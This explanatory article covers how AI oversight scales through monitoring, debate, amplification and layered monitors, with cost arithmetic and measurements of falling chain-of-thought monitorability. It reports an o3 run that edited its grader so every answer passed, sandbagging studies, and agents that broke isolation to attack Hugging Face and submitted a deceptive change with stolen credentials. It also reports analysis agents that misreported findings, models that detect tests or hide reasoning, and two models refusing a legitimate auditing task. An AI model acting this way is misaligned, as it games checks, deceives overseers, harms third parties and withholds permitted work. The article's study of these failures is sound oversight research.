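# Monitoring, debate and amplification: how AI oversight scales as models become more capable

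## What problem do monitoring, debate and amplification try to solve?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose output is too plentiful or too hard for people to check directly. Researchers have worked on it under that name since 2016, and most of their proposals, including monitoring, debate and amplification, use AI to help with the checking. Whoever does the checking is called the overseer, which can be a person, another model, or some combination. In monitoring, a model reads another model's actions, outputs or reasoning and flags what looks wrong. In debate, two AIs argue against each other before a weaker judge. In amplification, an overseer splits a hard question into parts that AI assistants answer.

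Suppose, for example, that a company asks an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by using tools such as a code editor, to move its billing system to a new database. A few hours later the agent delivers a 12,000-line change with a summary, and all the tests pass. Reading the change carefully, at 300 lines an hour, would take forty hours, but the reviewer, a competent engineer, has only four. One function in the change fails when two payments arrive at the same instant. The reviewer has never worked on that kind of code and could read the function twice without noticing the bug.

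The numbers are invented, but the situation is common. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted in the paper, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Passing tests are only partly reassuring, because Bodkin and colleagues expect an inattentive reviewer to miss faults such as incomplete implementations and faked tests.

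### Why a rating is only as good as the rater

Developers also use judgments like this reviewer's to train models, so a blind spot can affect much more than one code change. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

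If raters comparing two versions of the billing change cannot see the payment fault in one of them, they will pick whichever version reads better, and the reward model will learn to do the same. Training then does nothing to discourage the fault. Random mistakes are tolerable because they partly cancel over thousands of ratings, but errors that raters share do not. For instance, reward models tend to favour long answers, and Shah and colleagues suggest that tired raters who fall back on "longer is better" could make this worse. Raters may also favour answers that agree with their own opinions, which would teach a model to flatter.

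Replacing the human rater with an AI lowers the cost of rating but leaves much of the problem unsolved. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model critiques and revises answers using a written set of principles, and AI feedback replaces much of the human rating. The AI rater can read everything, but it still has to be able to spot the payment fault, and somebody still has to verify that the principles are right and that the rater applies them properly.

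Some tasks avoid this problem because a program can score them. In Go, for example, the rules determine who won. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes these tasks from those where a person can demonstrate or judge good work, and from harder tasks "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. A person might be able to judge the results of these harder tasks after several years, but that is far too slow for training. In practice, developers use a faster measure, such as reported user satisfaction, and a model that optimizes hard enough for that measure may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Large code changes don't fit neatly into any one group, because tests can score them automatically but only cover the failures that someone thought to test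 for.

### Two definitions, two difficulties

The term "scalable oversight" comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Amodei, Olah and colleagues illustrated it with an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, the robot would be judged by something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the robot learns from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, but these do not fully match what the user wants. Amodei and colleagues asked how to make the best use of a "limited oversight budget". One of their suggestions was to show the system its true reward on only a small share of attempts and have it learn which of the quicker signals predict that reward, and when.

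In that version of the problem, the right verdict is always available to anyone willing to pay for it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition that most later work cites, which describes supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". Under this definition, the right verdict may be unavailable at any price, because the people who would have to give it know less than the system does.

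The definitions describe two difficulties. One is volume, meaning more work than people have hours to check. The other is the capability gap, meaning how much more able the overseen system is than its overseer at the task in question. A reasonable way to tell them apart is to ask whether more time would help. With two free weeks, the reviewer of the billing change could read the unread lines but would still miss the payment fault. The survey *AI Alignment (2023)* makes much the same distinction, between the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of the behaviour that people have to evaluate.

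Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI will produce too much work for humans to oversee long before it produces work that experts cannot understand. That seems right for routine code if "experts" means the best specialists anywhere. But in practice whoever is free does the review, and that person will encounter work they cannot understand much earlier. Each problem also makes the other worse. A specialist with ten minutes checks about as well as a novice with an hour, and people who stop reading code may lose the ability to read it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers who learned a programming library with AI help understood it less well.

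Autonomous agents have the volume problem by design. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines them partly as systems that act far more often than people check on them.

### Sandwiching: how to study a gap that experts can still close

A capability gap is hard to study because we can't tell whether an oversight method worked if nobody can tell whether the AI's answer is right. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed a way around this called sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less able group supervises the model, and the more able group grades the result.

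One of the examples in Cotra's proposal is close to the billing case. Researchers first train a coding model on feedback from expert software engineers. Then they try to match its performance using only people who cannot write code, helped by whatever tools and procedures the researchers can devise. In the discussion below the post, Cotra endorsed keeping the experts, and any data from them, entirely out of the second training process. Otherwise the non-experts would be relying on knowledge they are supposed to do without.

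Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it does the task properly. The experts wait until then to compare the result with what they would have got by carefully supervising the model themselves. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and repeat the process. They want a method that makes the inner loop succeed the first time, because no one will be able to run the outer loop for a system that outperforms every expert.

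The first trial used a looser design. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and known correct answers replaced the experts. The two tasks happen to match the two difficulties. One used exam questions on specialist subjects that most participants had never studied. The other used questions about a story of about 5,000 words, which takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, and gave participants only five minutes.

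Results from such experiments may not carry over to more capable systems. One commenter on Cotra's post pointed out that business owners who know no law and lawyers who don't know what the owners want have faced this problem for centuries without finding a good general solution. The experiments may also create the wrong kind of gap between the judge and the system. Shah and colleagues note that hiding information from the judge in a debate experiment leaves the judge's reasoning intact, whereas a future system might also reason and persuade better than its judge. Using a weaker model as the judge captures some of that difference, but the model may be too poor at following arguments to stand in for a person. Sandwiching can also test a method only up to the level of the best available experts, so any conclusion about more capable systems is an extrapolation.

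### Three approaches

Monitoring is a way to choose which parts of the work people read, since they will not read most of it. In the billing example, a cheap model could follow every step the agent takes and flag the one where it rewrote a failing test. It would pass that step to a more capable model, and the engineer would get a short report pointing to a few dozen lines. Passing a flagged case upward is called escalation, and a system with several such levels and people at the top is called hierarchical monitoring. Anthropic already uses a version of it. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that summarizes what users do with Claude, then summarizes the summaries, so that staff can review the cases that look harmful.

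Debate addresses the capability gap by giving the system an equally capable opponent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it on the idea that a judge who could never find a flaw alone may still recognize one when a capable critic points to it. One copy of the model defends the billing change, and another is rewarded for discrediting it. If the second copy knows about the payment function, it has a strong incentive to mention it, and the engineer then has to settle a dispute about one function instead of searching 12,000 lines.

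Amplification strengthens the overseer without an opponent. The engineer asks AI assistants narrower questions, such as which functions handle payments and whether two calls to this function could overlap, and combines the answers into a verdict. In Christiano and colleagues' scheme, a model then learns to directly give the answers that this slow team of engineer and assistants would have given, a step known as distillation. The improved model serves as the assistant in the next round.

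Weak-to-strong generalization, a related idea, tries to train the strong model to generalize well from flawed supervision, without strengthening the overseer.

### Oversight in training and oversight in use

Oversight can be used to provide a training signal (the scores or labels a model learns from) or to monitor a finished system at work and catch what goes wrong. Debate and amplification were designed for the first use, and monitoring is mostly for the second.

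Irving and colleagues state that a model trained by debate can answer questions directly after training, without holding a debate. Amplification likewise stops breaking questions into subquestions once training ends. Both methods therefore use most of their resources before anyone uses the model, in the hope that it will keep behaving well without a judge. Monitoring doesn't rely on this, but it has to run for as long as the system does, and it needs more resources as use grows.

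Mistakes in oversight also have different effects during training and use. One bad rating among thousands barely changes a model in training, so errors there matter when they consistently lean in one direction. Once a system is in use, a single missed error can be disastrous if, for example, the agent has deleted the old billing records by the time anyone looks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop (2026)* argues for this reason that people need to supervise an agent while it runs, not just review its finished output.

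Shah and colleagues explain that a model trained against its own monitor may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. The monitor would then flag fewer problems and be less useful. This is a reason to keep monitoring and training separate, even though every fault a monitor catches could serve as a training example.

The division is not strict. Shah and colleagues suggest that a monitor that takes little compute could escalate its hardest cases to a debate, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight (2026)* presents a protocol designed from the start for systems in use. Oversight of systems in use is mostly cruder. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that a person deciding whether to accept a model's answer is usually in what debate researchers call a consultancy, where one AI argues for its answer and nobody argues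 back. The engineer who asks the agent to explain its own code change is in that position. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses a scalable oversight protocol from the research literature in production. They separately discuss techniques for controlling agents as they work, so their remark applies more to methods such as debate than to monitoring.

### Four measures

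*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate (2026)* describes the goal as reliably steering a more capable system with substantially fewer resources than that system has, even when the overseer could not reproduce its reasoning. Four measures show how close a method comes to this goal.

Human time is the scarcest resource. Cotra asked for evidence that the amount of human work would stay nearly the same if the model were 10 or 100 times larger, or if each task took 10 or 100 times longer to evaluate. By that standard, the engineer should still need only about an afternoon to review a change of 1.2 million lines. The human work also includes the hours people spend judging examples during training. Irving and colleagues planned to save most of those hours by training a model to predict the human judge's verdicts.

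Most methods save human time by using computing power, so the second measure is how much computing a method needs. A monitor has to read what the agent writes, and a debate needs two debaters and a judge for every question. Whether a method needs that computing once, in training, or again with every task can matter as much as the amount.

An overseer's accuracy means little unless we know how much more capable the model was than the overseer. A judge who is right nine times in ten about a slightly stronger model may do no better than chance with a much stronger one. An overseer can also err by either passing bad work or rejecting good work. A monitor that flags everything never misses bad work, so we also need to know its false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases it flags.

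Each method relies on something it does not check, and this is harder to quantify. Monitoring relies on the monitors to report what they see, but Shah and colleagues warn that an AI monitor could itself be misaligned and keep quiet. Debate relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues present as an empirical question. Amplification relies on someone being able to divide the problem into parts that can be answered separately and recombined without losing anything important. Dividing the problem could cause the payment fault to be missed, because the fault appears only when two pieces of code run at once.

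## Why does the work of monitoring grow as AI systems become more capable?

As AI agents improve, companies give them more work and let them run for longer, so monitors have more to read. The agents' work also becomes harder to follow, and serious faults become rarer and subtler, so monitors have to search through more harmless activity to find each one. Newer models can also do more of their thinking without writing it down, so monitors can learn less from their records about why they acted.

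AI monitors do the extra reading, so it mostly requires more computing power. The amount of human work depends on how many cases the monitors pass on and how long a person needs to judge each one.

The basic unit of monitoring is the transcript, a record of one agent's run. It contains the agent's actions, their results and usually its written reasoning, called its chain of thought. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which we can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitors therefore have to look for honest mistakes as well as unauthorised actions.

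### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000,000 transcripts a day and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, contain something bad. The company's monitor catches 95% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It sends human reviewers 950 real cases and 9,990 false alarms, and it misses 50 bad transcripts. Of the 10,940 cases the reviewers receive, 8.7% are real. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all takes about 1,820 hours, which is a full day's work for nearly 230 people.

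In general, if there are N transcripts, a share p of them are bad, the monitor catches a share c of the bad ones and has a false alarm rate of f, and each case takes m minutes, then the daily workload in minutes is

N × m × [p × c + (1 − p) × f].

When bad transcripts are rare, false alarms (the second half of the brackets) far outnumber real cases (the first half). The table changes one number in the example at a time.

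| Change to the example | Cases people receive | Share that are real | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10,940 | 8.7% | 1,823 |
| Monitor catches every bad transcript | 10,990 | 9.1% | 1,832 |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 1,949 | 48.7% | 325 |
| False alarm rate rises to 5% | 50,900 | 1.9% | 8,483 |
| Bad transcripts become ten times rarer | 10,094 | 0.9% | 1,682 |
| Ten times as many transcripts | 109,400 | 8.7% | 18,233 |
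| Each case takes an hour | 10,940 | 8.7% | 10,940 |

A developer improving the monitor can reduce the work most by lowering the false alarm rate. Cutting it from 1% to 0.1% removes more than four-fifths of the work, whereas catching the last 50 bad transcripts adds only about eight hours. The total work is also proportional to the number of transcripts and the minutes per case, but these depend largely on what the agents are doing.

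Rarer faults hardly change the total, but they make each real case take longer to find. In the original example, reviewers find a real case for every 1.9 hours of work. If bad transcripts become ten times rarer, each real case takes nearly 18 hours to find. This matters because models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor, as Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) put it. Reviewers who see almost only false alarms may also start to dismiss cases without really looking.

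If the company runs ten times as many agents, the false alarm rate must fall about seventyfold to keep the number of cases people receive at 10,940 a day, unless further layers of monitoring filter the flags first. Of those cases, 9,500 will now be real, which leaves room for 1,440 false alarms among almost ten million harmless transcripts, or a rate of about 0.014%.

Developers cannot choose a monitor's catch rate and false alarm rate independently. The monitor typically gives each transcript a suspicion score and flags those that reach a threshold the developer sets. With a higher threshold, people have fewer cases to read, but more bad transcripts get through.

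### How often AI auditors are right

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured this trade-off on transcripts that people had already labelled. The transcripts came from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, and showed such models attempting METR's benchmark tasks. Hall and Thompson had five models (GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) check the transcripts for two kinds of misbehaviour: reward hacking, where an agent cheats a task's scoring, and sandbagging, where it hides what it can do.

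Some of the cheating was blatant. In one run, OpenAI's o3 model had to solve a programming contest problem. It shared a software library with the grader, and it edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass. Its chain of thought described this, and all the auditors agreed with the human reviewers that it was reward hacking.

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that the best auditors, at a false alarm rate of 5%, caught about 98% of the reward hacking and between 71% and 81% of the sandbagging, with 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

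Three false alarms for every two real cases would be quite tolerable, but that ratio depends on how common misbehaviour is. At a 5% false alarm rate, it implies that roughly 3% or 4% of transcripts contain misbehaviour. If only 0.1% did, as in the worked example, an equally accurate auditor that caught 98% of them would raise about 51 false alarms for every real catch.

The catch rates may also overstate how often auditors catch subtle faults. Researchers typically produced the sandbagging cases by telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing those instructions out of its reasoning, so these cases may not resemble sandbagging that arises without instructions. If human reviewers missed a fault, they would label the transcript harmless, and an auditor that noticed the fault would be marked as raising a false alarm. These labeling errors should become more common as agents do work that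 is harder for reviewers to understand.

Hall and Thompson concluded that the auditors they tested were not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of bad behaviour, but were extremely useful for estimating how common it is. The second task is easier because known errors can be subtracted. If a monitor flags a share q of all transcripts, the share that are really bad is

p = (q − f) / (c − f).

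In the worked example, the monitor flags 1.094% of transcripts, and the formula correctly estimates that 0.1% are bad. But if the true false alarm rate were 0.9% instead of 1%, the same number of flags would mean that about 0.2% were bad, so a small error in the assumed rate can put the estimate off by a factor of two. Hall and Thompson's conclusion is therefore more convincing for fairly common misbehaviour than for rare and serious faults.

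### Few alerts from OpenAI's coding agents

The figures OpenAI published in March 2026 about its coding agents look much better than those in the worked example. According to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor read tens of millions of internal coding transcripts over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because OpenAI's staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model secretly works toward its own ends.

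Even if the total was only ten million transcripts and every alert was false, the false alarm rate would be 0.01%, one hundredth of the rate in the example. That is about seven alerts a day, which one person could review in little more than an hour at ten minutes each. So a large volume of transcripts does not have to produce much human work.

It is much less clear how many problems the monitor missed. OpenAI found that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, along with other incidents. But employees probably report mostly what they happen to notice while doing something else, so a monitor that caught only obvious misbehaviour could do equally well on this comparison, and would also produce very few alerts.

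Coverage was also incomplete. METR later estimated that OpenAI monitored roughly 75% to 94% of some internal agent traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

Reducing false alarms also takes human work, which the count of daily alerts doesn't include. When AISI built a monitor to find cheating in its model evaluations, its staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives. They also compared its output with cheating they had identified by hand, to estimate how much it missed. Even then, AISI treated the results as a lower bound on how often models tried to cheat. Developers will probably have to repeat some of this work when a new model behaves in new ways.

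### What one serious incident takes

Ten minutes may be enough to dismiss an obvious false alarm, but a serious case can take far longer. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages during a test of hacking skills, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the work needed to find out what had happened.

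The three investigators, two from METR and one from the research organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them many millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). They also had 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. They used roughly $400,000 of credits for AI analysis, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI had to raise the investigators' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

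People could not have read all this themselves. At 250 words a minute, a person would take about 100 hours to read a transcript of two million tokens. If all 1,300 transcripts were that long, one person would need about 65 working years to read them.

The transcripts were longer, and because the agents were working together, a message often made sense only alongside the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read it. The 1,200 agents made about 720,000 possible pairs, and although most pairs never interacted, the investigators had to find out which ones did. The agents had also developed their own vocabulary. For instance, they called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen an answer it was supposed to find by other means.

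The investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to get through the material, and many of these managed large groups of other agents. Together they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

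The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description, but the analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested the first analysis agent might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

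Wijk and colleagues thought a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they also thought the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. The investigators checked what they could and had to trust the analysis agents for much of the rest, even though some of the agents involved in the attack were running the same model.

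An investigation like this shows how much the human time per case can vary. Three people working eight hours a day for six days put in 144 hours, while OpenAI's 1,000 alerts would have taken about 167 hours at ten minutes each. One incident can therefore take nearly as much human time as five months of ordinary alerts, and it requires experts. The investigation is a poor guide to the cost of routine monitoring, though, since most transcripts need far less than $300 of analysis.

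### Less informative reasoning

Written reasoning makes monitoring easier because it often explains what an agent is trying to do. The o3 model that cheated on the programming problem wrote that the official scorer would accept every submission. Without that sentence, a monitor would have had to infer the edit's purpose from the code.

Monitors may not be able to rely on such explanations for much longer. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on interviews with 25 experts to study how AISI and others might lose the ability to oversee AI. It identifies more than twenty ways this could happen and describes chain of thought as the most informative signal currently available to monitors. It argues that watching only an agent's actions provides a minimum level of oversight and works best when harmful actions are obviously incriminating. Methods that examine a model's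 internal workings are promising but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

AISI has since tracked several of these properties by testing models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) found that many of them were weakening, some faster than expected.

One of the tests measures how well models solve maths problems without writing out any working. It rates each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The best earlier model in the tests had reached about six minutes. When a model solves a problem without written working, a monitor that reads chains of thought cannot see how it did so.

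*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reached a similar result with a wider range of tasks. It estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could complete tasks of probably 15 to 40 minutes half the time. Anything from eight minutes to an hour was possible, because Astra had solved nearly everything in the test set. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had earlier given a median forecast of 2028 for when models would pass seven minutes, but Astra's whole estimated range was above that, and it came out in September 2026.

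AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reported that recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. This finding is less worrying than the one about maths, because the models were following explicit instructions and AISI had no data on how often anything similar happens in normal use.

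Many models also recognise that they may be in a test. In 96% of runs in one pre-release evaluation, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This makes monitors harder to assess, because developers estimate a monitor's catch rate partly from test cases. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the estimate may not hold in everyday use.

AI developers report the same trend. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors.

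Ordinary progress in training seems to be part of the cause. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI reported that models that predict text better can also reason better without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over its written reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues called these two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but concluded that models would become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

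In the worked example, less informative reasoning would give the monitor weaker evidence. It would have to flag more harmless transcripts to catch the same share of bad ones, and reviewers would need longer to decide whether each flag is real.

### Better models also make better monitors

Progress in AI improves monitors as well as agents. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use one of the most capable AI agents to monitor another, so each new model can also become a new monitor. A more capable monitor should follow difficult work better and recognise more harmless behaviour as harmless. That would lower the false alarm rate, which affects human workload more than anything else a better monitor can change.

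Experiments support this view. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper from December 2025, found that a weak monitor was better at monitoring a strong agent when the monitor had more computing power, and that access to the agent's reasoning helped further. Developers can also change the agent. The paper found that a smaller model that reasons at greater length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, although it uses more computing power overall. A developer might reasonably use the extra computing power to save human time.

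Extra training may also restore some lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) described a method that rewards a model for writing reasoning that carries more information about its final output. The method does not use a monitor during training, which avoids teaching the model to satisfy one. Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable through earlier training, and monitorability improved in all three. They have not yet shown that it works on the most capable models, or that a company would adopt it if it made a product slower or less capable.

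If a company upgrades its monitor and its agents together, the agents' improvement may cancel some of the gain in detection. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents attempted a hidden second task alongside their assigned one, while another model reviewed their actions to try to detect it. The monitor's success depended on the relative strength of the two models.

Newer models are not automatically usable as monitors. Hall and Thompson also tried to use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 as auditors, but both refused to label the transcripts. A different prompt would probably have solved this, but they kept METR's wording to compare their results with METR's.

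The counterargument is strongest for volume. AI can already read far more than people can, and OpenAI's figures suggest that it can do so without sending people thousands of false alarms. The evidence is weaker for tasks that require judgment, as the errors in the Hugging Face investigation show. It is also weaker for written reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in the leading models of 2025, but OpenAI's results less than a year later suggest the opposite.

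AISI still considers monitoring useful, according to 凤凰网科技, especially when unusual behaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. But AISI sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. Whether people have more work depends mainly on whether false alarm rates fall faster than the number of transcripts grows. False alarm rates may well be falling that fast for obvious misbehaviour by coding agents, but no published figures yet show that developers can keep them low enough for rare and subtle faults while still catching most of the important ones.

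## How does a hierarchy of monitors work?

A hierarchy of monitors reduces a large amount of AI activity to an amount people have time to read. It can condense the activity, so that each level reads a shorter account than the level below, or filter it, so that each level reads fewer cases. A company can do both, as Anthropic does.

### Summarising the summaries

Anthropic developed hierarchical summarisation for a feature, released in October 2024, that lets Claude operate a computer. A monitor that scores requests one at a time can't detect some misuse of such a feature. For example, a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks.

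In the system that Sumers and colleagues describe, a model first reads one interaction (a user's prompt and Claude's response), which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. It writes a summary of a few hundred tokens covering what the user wanted, any real-world outcome, and details such as the language used. A model can then read hundreds of these summaries at once, usually from the same user, and write a report on what the user has been doing and what harm this might cause, citing representative interactions. A click farm becomes visible at this level because hundreds of summaries describe the same kind of click.

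The model also assigns the activity to a tier of harm, using definitions and examples in its prompt, and Anthropic uses the tiers to choose what people review. A reviewer reads the report first and, if it seems to show a violation, reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample helps because a model that misunderstood the user could also have cited misleading examples.

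The summariser has instructions to flag clearly harmful use even if the list of harms does not mention it. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover. A classifier trained only on known harms could easily have missed these attempts.

### What summaries leave out

Anthropic's staff compared summaries with the original interactions and rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge whether there was harm. If the same completeness rate held for a million interactions a day, 20,000 summaries would have serious gaps. Those gaps hardly matter for detecting a click farm, since hundreds of other summaries show the same pattern, but they matter much more if the harm is one action in one interaction. Sumers and colleagues also found the upper-level reports harder to check, because they contain more inference.

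Repeated summarising can lose far more. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had AI agents play 56 small games with hidden rules. Either a single agent played eight lives and kept its whole history, or eight agents played one life each and each left the next a note of up to 300 characters. The chain of notes lost between 19% and 48% of what an agent gained from its full history, depending on the model. Liu then let each writer see the complete record of earlier lives but kept the length limit. In the games where the loss had been largest, this recovered 70% to 82% of it. Most of this loss therefore came from summarising summaries rather than from the length limit.

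Anthropic's system should lose less information than the agent handoffs Liu studied, because it compresses only twice. Those handoffs are more like a monitor that follows one long agent run and keeps updating its notes. Liu's results suggest that such a monitor should go back to the transcript each time it rewrites them. But Liu's explanation, that a note can contain only what its writer has understood, also applies to Anthropic's design. A model that sees only one interaction may leave out a detail that becomes important when another model compares that interaction with 300 others.

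Summaries also often lose exact wording. If the billing agent deleted old payment records, a summary might say only that it "cleaned up the database". *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which covers the software that runs AI agents, lists instructions, decisions and measured facts among the hardest things to recover after a summary. It recommends restoring the user's words and the measurements verbatim. A monitor could similarly quote the commands that an agent ran.

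Summaries also change how people check an agent's work. A user study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that reviewers missed small errors with large effects. Grouping the agent's actions into steps gave them less to read but encouraged them to rely too much on the agent.

### Filtering in layers

In a layered filter, a cheap monitor reads everything, a stronger one reads what the cheap one flags, and people read what the stronger one flags. The total cost is

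N × (c₁ + f₁ × c₂ + f₁ × f₂ × cₕ),

where N is the number of cases, c₁ is what the cheap monitor costs per case, and f₁ is the share of all cases that it flags. The stronger monitor costs c₂ per case and flags a share f₂ of the cases it reads. A person's review of one case costs cₕ. Both f₁ and f₂ count every flag, including the correct ones, so they are not false alarm rates.

The table uses invented prices for a company with a million transcripts a day, where f₁ is 5% and f₂ is 4%.

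| Level | Cases read a day | Cost per case | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitor | 1,000,000 | $0.001 | $1,000 |
| Stronger monitor | 50,000 | $0.10 | $5,000 |
| People | 2,000 | $10 | $20,000 |

People read 0.2% of the transcripts but account for more than three-quarters of the cost, so halving the share that the stronger monitor flags for them would save $10,000 a day. Making the cheap monitor free would save only $1,000. Without the cheap monitor, however, the stronger one would have to read every transcript, which would cost $100,000 a day.

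*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that the cost per case depends on how often a monitor rereads the same text. Suppose a conversation has 100 messages of 1,000 tokens each. A monitor that reads each message once reads 100,000 tokens. One that rereads the whole conversation after every new message reads about five million, and about a hundred times as many if the conversation is ten times longer. Rereading gives the monitor more context, but for long agent runs it may be affordable only at the upper levels.

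*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter of this kind, which Google DeepMind built to detect people trying to use Gemini for cyberattacks. Its first level is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal states. The model has already computed these states, so the probe adds very little computation. The filter passes prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to the language model produced fewer errors than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. One version did better than the language model alone and cost about a fiftieth as much to run.

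Other filters save less. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that running a probe first typically gave the same performance for a third to a half of the cost. In *StepShield* (2026), fixed rules settled 74.2% of agents' steps and a language model handled the rest. The share settled by rules barely changed when the proportion of misbehaving agents rose from 1% to 20%.

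An extra level of monitoring is not always worthwhile. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) added a language model to review uncertain cases in a system that detects malicious software. The model reviewed 31.1% of 12,439 cases and doubled the average cost of analysis, but raised a standard accuracy score by only 0.0041 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first level presumably left few mistakes for the model to correct.

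### Every level can drop a real case

If a case must receive a flag at every level to reach a person, the catch rates multiply:

D = d₁ × d₂ × d₃,

where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the shares of bad cases that each level catches among those it receives. Three levels that each catch 95% catch about 86% together. Ten such levels would catch about 60%, as *Optimal Reserve Price for Online Ads Trading Based on Inventory Identification* (2017) calculates for a filter used in online advertising.

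Companies might accept the extra missed cases because false alarm rates multiply too. In the last section's example, one monitor sent people 950 real cases and 9,990 false alarms a day. Suppose the company adds a second monitor that keeps 95% of the real cases and removes 90% of the false alarms. People now receive about 1,900 cases a day instead of 10,940, and their work falls from 1,823 hours a day to about 317. The number of real cases that nobody sees rises from 50 a day to about 98.

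Developers may not know d₂ and d₃, because they often test each monitor separately on the same set of cases. If three monitors each catch 95% of that set, the filter as a whole could catch anywhere from 85%, if they all miss different cases, to 95%, if they all miss the same ones. Either way, an upper level cannot recover something that the first level passed as harmless.

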